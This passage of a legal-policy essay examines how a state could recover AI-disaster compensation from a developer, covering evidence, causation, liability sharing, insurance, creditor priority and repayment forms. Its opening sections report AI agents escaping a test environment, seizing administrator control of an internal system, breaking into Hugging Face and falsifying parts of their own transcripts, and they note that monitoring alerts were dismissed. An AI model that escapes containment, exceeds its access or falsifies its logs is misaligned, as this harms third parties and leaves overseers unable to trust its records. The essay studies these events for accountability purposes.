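The state next has to show what the agent did, and the agent's own logs may be wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it checked, though only on a small scale. The hospitals' network records would be valuable because the agent would have had less opportunity to alter them. Investigators could also rerun a preserved copy of the agent to see how often it misbehaves, but this would not show what it did on the day of the catastrophe.

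Courts don't always need this much detail. Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor who criticized the Illinois liability shield, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that a court could reasonably infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light, without examining its data. The inference is weaker for the hospital outage, because the contractor's settings or an employee's instruction might explain the shutdown instead.

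Even perfect logs record only what the agent did, but the trigger depends on what the developer did. The law has no settled way of treating an agent as the wrongdoer. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, August 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company could face liability under the main US hacking statute when an autonomous agent did the hacking. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected the idea that OpenAI's agent had rebelled. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. If he is right, the state should concentrate on the people who set the task, chose the safeguards and decided to continue.

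In the hospital case, the best evidence of such a decision is the tester's memo about the three bad runs. US courts generally let a plaintiff use employees' statements about their work against their employer, so the memo would probably be admissible. The state would also want the team lead's messages, the summary the executives saw and any earlier reports of bugs in the simulation.

The developer might try to keep its investigation secret by having lawyers supervise it. Capital One tried this with a report by the security firm Mandiant after hackers stole customers' data in 2019. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand the report over, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. An AI statute could avoid that dispute by requiring developers to send the government a factual incident report within a fixed time.

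### What a recovery suit over Hugging Face would still need

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented example of what outsiders can learn about an AI developer's conduct and how long it takes. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its data, and did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Early accounts described one or two agents, but in late August METR's investigation put the number at about 700, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

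OpenAI published the most useful evidence for a plaintiff in a technical report on August 26. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, preserved its stored data, made repairs, and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were on the public internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

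California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had conceded in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major lab had identified. If every lab did know of the problem, that supports California's claim that OpenAI could foresee it. But if every lab also ran its tests in the same way, OpenAI can argue that it met the industry's standard.

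If the state had compensated victims of this attack and wanted the money back, it would still have a lot to prove:

- **Who decided.** The state would need the names of the people who let the June test continue, what they knew and whether they had the authority to stop it. OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the significance of the agents' communications.
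- **What the agents were told to do.** Forlini notes that OpenAI left the researchers' prompt out of its report.
- **What a careful developer would have done.** The state would need evidence of how other companies respond when agents break out of a test.
- **Whether stopping would have prevented the attack.** OpenAI had blocked the route the agents used in June, and they got out in July through a different, previously unknown flaw. The state would reply that the company should have kept the tests suspended until it understood why the agents kept escaping.
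- **What the attack cost.** Someone would have to measure each victim's losses.

California's suit may bring out some of this evidence, but the state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and take away profits. It isn't trying to recover compensation it has paid.

### Using outside evaluators as witnesses

Evaluators who already work inside a developer could save the state months of investigation. Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to that of employees in October 2026, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The METR team has six members, and Anthropic can require certain redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

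OpenAI followed in November with narrower pilots. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control, and may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but many safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

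A court could use evaluators' findings, though probably not by reading their published reports. US courts generally exclude a written report offered to prove that its contents are true, unless an exception applies or its author testifies. An evaluator could testify about what they saw, or as an expert if their methods were sound enough. Evaluators' warnings to the company would be even more useful. If an evaluator had emailed the head of safety in March about the three bad runs, the email could show that the developer knew of the danger, even if the judge would not accept it as proof that the agent was dangerous.

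The developer's lawyers would look for weaknesses in the evaluator's work, and METR has disclosed the limits of its Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI set the period it covered and could redact non-public information. There was so much material that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and the agents were often unreliable. METR took no fee, but it used an estimated $400,000 of free computing credits. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but a state seeking $25 billion would want its own experts to examine the original transcripts.

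A government investigator's report would carry more weight. In *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court let a jury see a Navy investigator's conclusion about the likely cause of a plane crash, because federal rules allow findings from trustworthy official investigations as evidence. Yet Congress bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from damages suits, which keeps the board from becoming a witness for one side. The parties may still use its investigators' factual findings.

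The same compromise would work for embedded evaluators. If their opinions could cost a developer $25 billion, the developer would have a strong reason to invite fewer evaluators or narrow their access. A recovery statute could keep evaluators' conclusions out of court but let the state use any test results, warnings and records they had seen. This would work better if the law also required developers to admit evaluators, since a company can end a voluntary program when the findings become uncomfortable.

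### When somebody else also caused the harm

Developers will often be able to blame someone else. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power company, the developer will argue that the crime was an intervening cause, which breaks the link between the developer's carelessness and the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts increasingly reject this defense if the misuse was foreseeable, and that AI companies' public warnings make it easier to argue that it was. But they note that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, so the outcome could vary by state.

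In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House recommends that states not hold developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models, as Gabrielle Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. If Congress made this recommendation binding, it would need to exempt the state's own right of recovery.

Customers can also remove safeguards. Suppose the hospitals' contractor had turned off a setting that made the agent ask permission before shutting down a machine. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that the maker of a plastic-molding machine was not liable for injuries to a worker whose employer had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where the owner of a meat grinder had removed its guard, the same court held that a manufacturer could still have a duty to warn about the danger of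 doing so. The state would therefore want the developer's usage data. If a third of customers turned the permission setting off, the developer would have difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen the contractor doing the same.

If thieves steal a model's weights, the state's case depends on how well the developer guarded them. Two California Supreme Court cases about stolen vehicles show how judges might differ. In 1954 the court held that a driver who left her keys in her car was not responsible for the thief's careless driving. A year later it held that the owners of an unlocked bulldozer had a duty to guard against strangers starting it, because it was far more dangerous than a car and few people knew how to stop it. Powerful model weights seem more like the bulldozer. The state would then need access logs and security audits to prove that the protection was inadequate and that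 better protection would probably have stopped the theft.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can get them without breaking in, so the conduct in question is the developer's decision to publish. The state would need the tests the developer ran before release, including any on how easily users could remove the safeguards. Proving which model caused the harm could be harder, because the developer has no logs of what happens on other people's computers, and the only evidence might be on the attacker's machine.

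Several models can also contribute to one disaster. If one developer's model writes the malicious code and another's fails to block it, each can be a cause. Causation is harder to prove if the attacker used two models and nobody can tell which wrote the part that did the damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and a pellet hit their companion's eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. The same rule could apply to two developers that had both met the trigger, although it would be unfair to one whose safeguards had been reasonable.

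### Dividing the bill

The US has few precedents for splitting responsibility between developers, deployers (the businesses that put an AI system to use) and users. Eastland reported that legal experts doubted in October 2026 that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws were strong enough for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for harm caused by AI agents. It was also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. In August an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to win a hacking claim over AI agents that the company Perplexity had sent into customers' accounts. But those agents were acting for human users, as the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out, so the ruling offers little guidance on an agent acting on its own.

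In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died by suicide proceed with her lawsuit over the design of an AI chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) treats that ruling as a sign that developers can be liable for how they design their systems. The ruling was preliminary, and the judge did not decide anyone's share of the blame. A draft Senate bill would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

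A legislature has three main options for dividing liability in a recovery suit. Each party could owe only its own share, each could owe the full amount (joint liability), or the developer alone could owe everything. Suppose a court finds the developer 40 percent responsible for the outage, the contractor 50 percent, and a hospital chain whose employee gave a reckless instruction 10 percent. All three have met the trigger. The contractor can pay $2 billion and the hospital chain $1 billion.

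| Rule | Developer pays | Contractor pays | Hospital chain pays | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owes only its own share | $16 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $21 billion |
| Each owes the full amount | $25 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $12 billion |
| The developer owes everything | $25 billion | $0 | $0 | $15 billion |

Under the first rule, the public bears $18 billion of the contractor's $20 billion share because the contractor can't pay it. The second rule moves much of that loss to the developer. This is harsh on a company that was less than half to blame, but it is easier to defend if the company was grossly negligent and the outage would not have happened without its mistake. Many US states would not apply the second rule in full, because they limit joint liability to certain losses or to defendants above a set share of fault.

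Channeling all liability to the developer spares the state from arguing about each party's share, but it gives the contractor no financial reason to configure the agent properly unless the developer can sue the contractor afterward. The best arrangement is probably to make a developer that met the trigger jointly liable and everyone else liable only for their own share. The developer and the contractor could then dispute their contributions in a separate case, after the state had its judgment.

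### Proving that the payments were reasonable

The state holds the evidence for the last step, but if the fund had paid 300,000 claims, a court could not examine them one by one. It could check a random sample instead. If 6 percent of the money in the sample had been paid out without justification, the court would take 6 percent, or $2.4 billion, off the $40 billion. The remaining $37.6 billion would still be far more than the developer could pay.

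Florida used a similar approach against tobacco companies. A 1994 law let the state sue for what it had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health program for people on low incomes. The state could use statistics to prove causation and losses. In 1996 the Florida Supreme Court upheld most of the law but struck down a provision that let the state withhold the patients' identities, because the companies needed them to challenge improper payments. The companies settled the next year for $11.3 billion. An AI statute should authorize sampling but give the developer access to the files, with patients' names visible only to its lawyers and experts.

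### Why a government might not want to win

A government with a strong case may still prefer not to sue. Suppose a government institute had tested the hospital agent before release, seen it shut down the wrong machines and raised no objection. US courts rarely bar a government's claim because an official made a mistake, but the developer could cite the institute's silence in its defense. The developer would also demand the officials' emails and question the officials under oath, which the government could avoid by settling quickly.

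The government may also depend on the company. If the defense ministry used the developer's agents, a $25 billion judgment could put its supplier out of business. Ministers who had promoted the developer as a national champion might also fear losing the market to a foreign rival.

Officials sometimes investigate a company despite their earlier involvement with it. Delaware's Department of Justice subpoenaed OpenAI about a year after approving its restructuring as a for-profit company, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. But officials would find it much more embarrassing to have cleared the product that failed than to have approved a company's legal structure.

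India's handling of the Bhopal disaster shows how badly a claimant with a conflict of interest can do. In December 1984, toxic gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9 percent of the firm that ran the plant, and the Indian government owned or controlled 22 percent. In 1985, India passed a law giving the central government the exclusive right to represent the victims. The government claimed $3.3 billion, then settled in February 1989 for $470 million, about 14 percent of its claim, without first hearing the victims.

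Some victims challenged the 1985 law, partly because the government was a shareholder. India's Supreme Court upheld it in December 1989, reasoning that nobody else could represent them all. In 2010 the government asked the court for more than $1 billion in additional compensation, and the court refused in 2023.

The settlement was easier to justify than its size suggests. The victims had been waiting for more than four years, and a court might not have made the American parent pay for its subsidiary's accident. The record also doesn't prove that the government accepted less because of its shareholding. Under pay-and-recover, the victims would already have their money, so the state would be under less pressure to settle early, but the other reasons for accepting a low settlement would remain.

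### Who should decide

If the statute doesn't address whether to sue, the government's lawyers will normally decide. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. This discretion lets officials drop weak cases, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a case was dropped because it was weak or because it was awkward to pursue.

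A legislature could instead require a lawsuit. Under the Oil Pollution Act, the attorney general "shall" sue to recover what the oil spill fund has paid if the fund's head asks. A duty to sue over every AI disaster would produce some hopeless cases, but their cost would be small compared with the sums at stake. A case that cost $200 million and had only a 10 percent chance of recovering $25 billion would still recover $2.5 billion on average. The larger problem is that a government can comply by filing a suit and then settling it for very little.

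An independent body would have fewer reasons to do that. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) pays depositors when a bank fails, takes over the bank's legal claims and can sue its directors for gross negligence. Banks pay for the deposit insurance fund, so the FDIC has a reason to get the money back. An AI recovery body could work similarly, with its own lawyers, a fixed budget and no role in testing or buying AI. But independence is hard to guarantee, because a government that can dismiss the body's leaders can put pressure on them.

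Others could sue if the official body declined. Under the False Claims Act, private citizens can sue on the US government's behalf over fraud against it, and they keep 25 to 30 percent of the money recovered if the government doesn't join the case. A quarter of a $25 billion recovery would be $6.25 billion, so an AI statute would need to offer a much smaller share. Victims may not be good substitutes for the official body, because a family that the fund has paid in full has nothing left to win, though a business with unpaid losses would still have money to recover.

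State attorneys general are a more promising backup. After the Hugging Face attack, officials from both parties investigated OpenAI without waiting for the federal government. But attorneys general also have their own political motives, and several might sue for the same money. A statute could let a court choose one of them to bring the case and require that all the money recovered go to the compensation fund.

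Ideally, an independent body would have two years to sue or publish its reasons for not suing. If it declined, a state could ask a court for permission to take over the case. A judge would also have to approve any settlement, after hearing from victims with unpaid losses. If the evidence suggested a 60 percent chance of collecting $25 billion, the claim would be worth about $15 billion before legal costs, and the body would have to explain why it wanted to settle for, say, $3 billion.

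## Collecting from a developer that may not be able to pay

If a court awarded the state $40 billion, the state would still have to find the developer's assets and get to them before other creditors did. Most existing schemes that pay first and collect later have recovered little of what they spent.

### What existing schemes get back

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund publishes some of the clearest figures on recovery. GAO's *U.S. Coast Guard National Pollution Funds Center* (2015) covers fiscal years 2011 through 2013 and leaves out the Deepwater Horizon spill, whose size would have skewed the results. For all other spills in those years, the fund paid out more than $360 million, billed the companies responsible for $272 million and collected $39 million. That is about 14 cents for each dollar billed, though companies may have paid some of those bills later.

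The government never billed anyone for much of the money in the larger payments. Some companies had reached their limit of liability, and in other cases the government could not establish every element of liability or find out where the oil came from. Recovered money goes back into the fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax*, so somebody else has to make up whatever the government doesn't collect. A tax on oil supplied about 60 percent of the fund's revenue in those three years.

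Polluters pay a much larger share by a different measure. GAO counted 51 spills between 1990 and 2007 that cost more than $1 million each, and estimated their total cost at $860 million to $1.1 billion. The companies responsible paid 72 to 78 percent of that, according to Professional Mariner. But this figure includes what companies spent directly on cleanup and claims, whereas the 14 cents covers only bills from the fund, which often pays because a company can't or won't. An AI fund that paid every victim would also have to bill developers that were willing to pay, so neither figure predicts how much it would recover.

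Under Superfund, the US program for cleaning up toxic waste sites, the Environmental Protection Agency can clean a site and sue the polluters for the cost, or it can make them do the work. By 2015 companies had committed more than $30 billion, mostly in cleanup work, with a much smaller part going to repay the agency's past spending. Where the polluters had gone out of business, the public paid. An AI developer could likewise repair hospital networks at its own expense, but most of the $40 billion would be for deaths and lost business, which repairs can't compensate for.

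France's asbestos fund, FIVA, compensates victims and then takes over their claims, usually against an employer. Around 2020 it was paying victims roughly €300 million a year and recovering a few tens of millions. Asbestos diseases can take 30 or 40 years to appear, and by then many employers no longer exist. Another French office, ONIAM, pays victims of medical accidents when the doctor's or hospital's insurer refuses to make an offer. A court can then order the insurer to repay ONIAM, plus a penalty of up to 15 percent. Although these insurers can pay, France's national audit court criticized ONIAM in 2017 for doing a poor job of collecting from them.

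Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau tries to recover money from drivers who rarely have any. A driver repaying a £500,000 injury claim at £50 a month would need 833 years. A levy on insurers pays for most of the bureau's work, and would have to even if the bureau won every case.

### How Japan paid for Fukushima

The Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 is the closest case in scale to the hospital outage. By 2025 the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had paid more than ¥11 trillion (about $71 billion at 155 yen to the dollar) for compensation and decontamination. Japanese law made TEPCO liable without limit and without proof of fault, but had required only ¥120 billion of financial security for the plant, about 1 percent of what TEPCO had paid.

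The government kept TEPCO in business so that it could pay the evacuees, farmers and businesses. A public fund, set up in September 2011, receives special bonds from the government and cashes them to give TEPCO money as it needs it. Every company with nuclear reactors owes the fund a yearly contribution, and TEPCO owes an additional one that depends on its finances. The fund passes these contributions on to the treasury.

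The government has had to raise the limit on these bonds several times, from ¥5 trillion in 2011 to ¥15.4 trillion in December 2023.

| Cost | Estimate in December 2023 | Planned source of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | ¥9.2 trillion | TEPCO, the other nuclear utilities, and charges on electricity customers |
| Decontamination | ¥4.0 trillion | Profit from selling the public fund's shares in TEPCO |
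| Interim storage of contaminated soil | ¥2.2 trillion | The government's energy budget |

TEPCO also has to pay about ¥8 trillion to dismantle the wrecked reactors.

The regular contributions total roughly ¥200 billion a year. TEPCO pays only about a third, so most of the money comes from utilities that had nothing to do with the accident, and ultimately from their customers. TEPCO's additional contribution fell to zero in fiscal 2022, when high fuel prices pushed the company into a loss. In 2018, when the limit was still ¥13.5 trillion, Japan's Board of Audit estimated that the treasury would get its money back sometime between fiscal 2034 and 2051. TEPCO pays no interest on the bonds, so taxpayers bear the interest cost even if the treasury gets all its money back.

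The share sale is even less certain. The public fund bought ¥1 trillion of TEPCO shares in 2012, which gave it just over half the votes. To make a profit of ¥4 trillion, it would have to sell them for five times what it paid.

Keeping TEPCO out of bankruptcy protected its lenders more than its shareholders, who lost most of their money and stopped receiving dividends. Bondholders were paid in full. Under Japanese electricity law, TEPCO's bonds ranked ahead of ordinary claims, so in a bankruptcy the bondholders would have been paid before the evacuees. That was a good reason to avoid bankruptcy, but the rescue also means that anyone lending to a Japanese utility can expect the same and has less reason to worry about how safely it runs its reactors. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to personally pay the company ¥13.3 trillion for failing to prepare for a tsunami. They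 could never have paid it, and an appeals court overturned the order in June 2025.

The rescue also gave the Japanese government a financial interest in TEPCO's success, which depends heavily on restarting its reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The nuclear regulator still barred TEPCO from operating that plant from 2021 to late 2023 over security failures, but an AI developer's regulator might be less independent. If a government rescued the developer in the hospital case on similar terms, its chance of recovering $40 billion would depend on hospitals continuing to buy the agent.

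### Why a rich developer may have little to collect

The $25 billion in the example is what remains after other people have taken their share. The invented figures below show how a developer with $95 billion of assets could be left with that amount.

| Asset | Value before the outage | Collectable after judgment | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $22 billion | $14 billion | The company spent it on operating losses and lawyers |
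| Chips and data centers | $35 billion | $4 billion | They sold for $20 billion, and secured lenders took $16 billion |
| Models and software | $35 billion | $5 billion | Few buyers wanted an agent that had shut down hospitals |
| Shares in other companies | $2.7 billion | $1.7 billion | AI share prices fell after the disaster |
| Insurance | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | Nothing, if the insurers pay |

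A secured lender has a claim on a particular asset and is paid first when it is sold. Developers that borrow to buy chips usually pledge the chips as collateral, so the state may recover little from the equipment that makes these developers look wealthy.

Real developers can be much better off than this one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from Anthropic's share-offering prospectus that the company had about $131 billion on hand. Anthropic could pay the whole $40 billion today and have most of its money left.

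*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and that chip leases could bring its commitments to $750 billion. It must pay much of this no matter how little computing it uses. Its revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. After a disaster, a developer in this position could lose its customers while still owing these payments. Its cash might be gone by the time the state won its case, perhaps four years later.

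The cloud companies would then be creditors too. US bankruptcy law limits what a landlord can claim for a broken lease on a building, but it has no similar limit designed for broken computing contracts. The cloud companies would normally have to subtract from their claims whatever they earned by selling the computing power to someone else. This would help the state much more if demand for AI stayed strong than if the disaster had frightened customers away from AI.

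If a developer goes bankrupt, the trustee normally has to sell its assets, including its models, for the best available price. The highest bidder for a powerful model might be a company with weak security or a front for a hostile government. A recovery statute should let the government veto a buyer, even though fewer bidders would mean a lower price.

The money may also belong to a different company in the same group. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a Superfund case, the Supreme Court held that a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's pollution merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary. The government has to show that the parent ran the polluting plant itself, or persuade the court to disregard the separation between the companies. If the subsidiary that sold the hospital agent only rented the model from its parent, the state could win its case against a company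 with almost no assets.

Courts can sometimes undo such arrangements. The oil and chemical company Kerr-McGee moved its valuable oil and gas business into a new company and left decades of pollution liabilities with the old one, which became Tronox and went bankrupt in 2009. A court found in 2013 that the move had been fraudulent. Anadarko, which had bought the oil business, agreed the next year to pay $5.15 billion, but by then more than eight years had passed since the split. An AI statute could spare the state a long lawsuit by requiring the developer's parent company to guarantee repayment before the group releases a model. It could also let a court freeze large dividends and asset transfers as soon as the fund starts paying victims.

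### Whether insurance would pay the state

Insurance increases what the state can collect by adding the insurer's money to the developer's. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. Anthropic also says in the filing that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

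In a prospectus, companies list every danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so these warnings are not estimates. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one large bill, the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

More insurance may become available. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and pricing. For the worst disasters, it suggests other sources of cover, including a mutual insurer owned by the developers, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. In the hospital case, a $5 billion policy would raise the collectable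 total from $25 billion to nearly $30 billion, but taxpayers would still have to pay more than $10 billion.

Large developers may insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, expects this if outside insurers exclude catastrophic AI risk, but objects that a captive is not independent enough to act as a check on its owner. A captive also brings in little new money unless it buys insurance from others. It could still help the state if the law stopped the parent from borrowing back the reserves, because $5 billion set aside in advance would still be available after the developer's other cash had run out.

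Even a large policy might not pay out, because the state can recover the full amount only if the developer committed serious misconduct, which also gives insurers grounds to refuse. Trout notes that insurers may reject claims if the policyholder acted with gross negligence or recklessness. Many US states allow insurance for gross negligence, so coverage there depends on the policy's terms. California's insurance code expressly frees insurers from paying for a policyholder's willful acts.

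The insurer could also argue that its policy covers damages owed to victims, not repayments to the state. This argument is strongest against statutory recourse, which is separate from the victims' claims. A developer's policy could seem large enough to cover a hospital outage but pay nothing once the state had compensated the patients.

The Oil Pollution Act deals with part of this problem. A ship's insurer or other guarantor is directly liable to claimants up to the guaranteed amount, and it can refuse to pay because of the owner's willful misconduct but not because of the owner's gross negligence. An AI statute could copy that rule and state that the guarantee covers the government's recovery claim. It could also require the insurer to pay even after willful misconduct and let it recover the money from the developer. British motor insurers already have to pay claims against some customers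 who deceived them. Insurers would charge more for this and might offer less coverage, so the compulsory amount would have to be modest.

A grossly negligent developer with $2 billion or even $5 billion of insurance would still lose nearly everything it owned. Some people would object to letting a developer insure against its own gross negligence at all. That objection would be reasonable if a policy covered the full $40 billion, but no such policy exists.

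### Paying the victims or the state first

Suppose the state has paid $40 billion and other victims have $5 billion of losses that the fund did not cover. Some have brain injuries that appeared after the deadline for claims, and others own businesses that the fund's rules left out. The developer owes $45 billion in total but has only $25 billion.

If all claimants share in proportion to their claims, each gets about 56 cents on the dollar, so the state collects $22.2 billion and the victims $2.8 billion. If the victims are paid first, they collect their full $5 billion and the state collects $20 billion, which costs taxpayers about $2.2 billion.

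Other creditors' claims can change these figures far more than that choice does. Suppose the cloud companies also have valid claims of $45 billion for broken contracts, ranking equally with everyone else's.

| Creditors and rule | Victims collect | State collects | Cloud companies collect | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cloud claim, equal shares | $2.8 billion | $22.2 billion | No claim | $17.8 billion |
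| No cloud claim, victims first | $5 billion | $20 billion | No claim | $20 billion |
| Cloud claim, equal shares | $1.4 billion | $11.1 billion | $12.5 billion | $28.9 billion |
| Cloud claim, state tops up victims from its own share | $5 billion | $7.5 billion | $12.5 billion | $32.5 billion |

A legislature could adopt the arrangement in the last row even if it cannot change the ranking of creditors. A US state, for instance, cannot rewrite federal bankruptcy law, but it can tell its own compensation fund to hand over part of what it collects. The cloud companies would have no grounds to complain, because they would get the same $12.5 billion either way.

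Customers could also compete for the developer's money. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities. If the developer in the example had promised to cover the hospitals' liability to patients, the hospitals could claim too. Liability caps in other contracts might not limit such claims. Anthropic has warned that its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what its agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

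Under US law, the order of payment would depend on whether the developer was in bankruptcy. Outside bankruptcy, a federal statute puts the government's claims first in many cases where a debtor is insolvent. That statute doesn't apply in bankruptcy, where the government's recovery claim and the victims' claims would probably rank equally. So the victims could receive $2.8 billion more if the developer filed for bankruptcy. Under an older principle, someone who pays part of another person's loss should not compete with that person to recover the rest, but this would not clearly help victims whom the fund never paid.

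A legislature could also put the state and the victims ahead of commercial lenders. In the *Redwater* case (2019), Canada's Supreme Court held that a bankrupt oil company's assets had to go toward cleaning up its old wells before repaying its secured lender. The case for doing this with AI is that a bank, unlike a potential victim, can inspect a developer's safety record and charge for the risk. The rule would make borrowing more expensive for all developers, including careful ones. As a compromise, disaster claims could take priority only up to a fixed share of the developer's assets, such as 20 percent, so that lenders could price the risk in advance.

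### A lump sum, installments, shares or a cap

The state could take the $25 billion at once. That is the safest choice for taxpayers, and it wouldn't necessarily require switching off the agent everywhere. A bankruptcy court can sell a working business to new owners and give the proceeds to creditors, so the old shareholders would lose their investment but hospitals would keep their software. However, a hurried sale usually brings in less, and perhaps only a rival developer could afford to buy the business.

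Installments let the state share in money the developer has not earned yet. Suppose the company keeps operating, earns $25 billion a year and pays the state 10 percent of it. It would repay the full $40 billion in 16 years. But money paid later is worth less, and at an interest rate of 5 percent the 16 payments are worth about $27 billion today, barely more than the lump sum. If the company also has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, and the state gets nothing after it fails, the payments are worth only $19 billion. Charging 5 percent interest on the unpaid balance would not solve the problem, because the company would then need 33 years to clear the debt at the same annual payment.

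BP's response to the Deepwater Horizon spill is a best case for installments, because BP was rich enough to pay. It set up a $20 billion trust for claims and other expenses, and by the end of May 2011 it had paid more than $700 million of federal and state cleanup costs, according to GAO. BP paid into the trust over several years and pledged some of its US oil assets as security in the meantime. An AI developer's pledge would be worth less if lenders already had a claim on its chips.

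Installments also give the state a reason to protect the company. In 1998 the big US tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states an expected $206 billion over 25 years, in amounts that depend on cigarette sales. Five years later an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict for smokers. The company warned that it might have to file for bankruptcy and miss its next payment to the states, and attorneys general from many states asked the court to reduce the bond. An attorney general whose state relies on 10 percent of an AI developer's revenue might also be reluctant to see a regulator take the developer's main product off the market.

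The state could instead take shares in the developer. If it received half the company, its stake would be worth $30 billion if the company was worth $60 billion five years later, and nothing if the company failed. The US government made about $23 billion from its 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG but lost more than $10 billion on its rescue of General Motors. Paying in new shares also leaves the company its cash to fix its agent, and the cost falls on the existing owners, whose shares lose value.

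Taking shares in a developer may not give the state control of it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while a trust with no financial interest in the company chooses a majority of the directors. If the state held half of the ordinary shares, it would be entitled to profits, but the founders could outvote it. That may be an advantage, since a government that regulates and buys AI probably should not also manage a developer. Anthropic already has a class of nonvoting shares, held mainly by business partners, and a state could accept something similar. Even without votes, the state would profit from a higher share price, so the law should require an independent trustee to sell the shares by a fixed date.

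With a cap on recourse, the state gives up some of the money in advance. If the cap were $10 billion, the developer in the example would keep $15 billion that the state could otherwise collect. In return, the company would probably survive, and insurers and lenders would know the most it could owe. A fixed cap is a poor bargain when the developer is rich. If a company with $131 billion on hand caused the same outage, the cap would excuse it from $30 billion it could easily pay. A cap set at 80 percent of the developer's net assets would leave the example company with $5 billion to restart its business and would not reduce the richer company's bill.

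| Form of repayment | State collects if the developer recovers | State collects if it fails after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum of all collectable assets | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| 10 percent of revenue | $40 billion over 16 years | $7.5 billion, plus a claim on whatever is left |
| Half the shares | $30 billion, if the company is then worth $60 billion | $0 |
| Lump sum capped at $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

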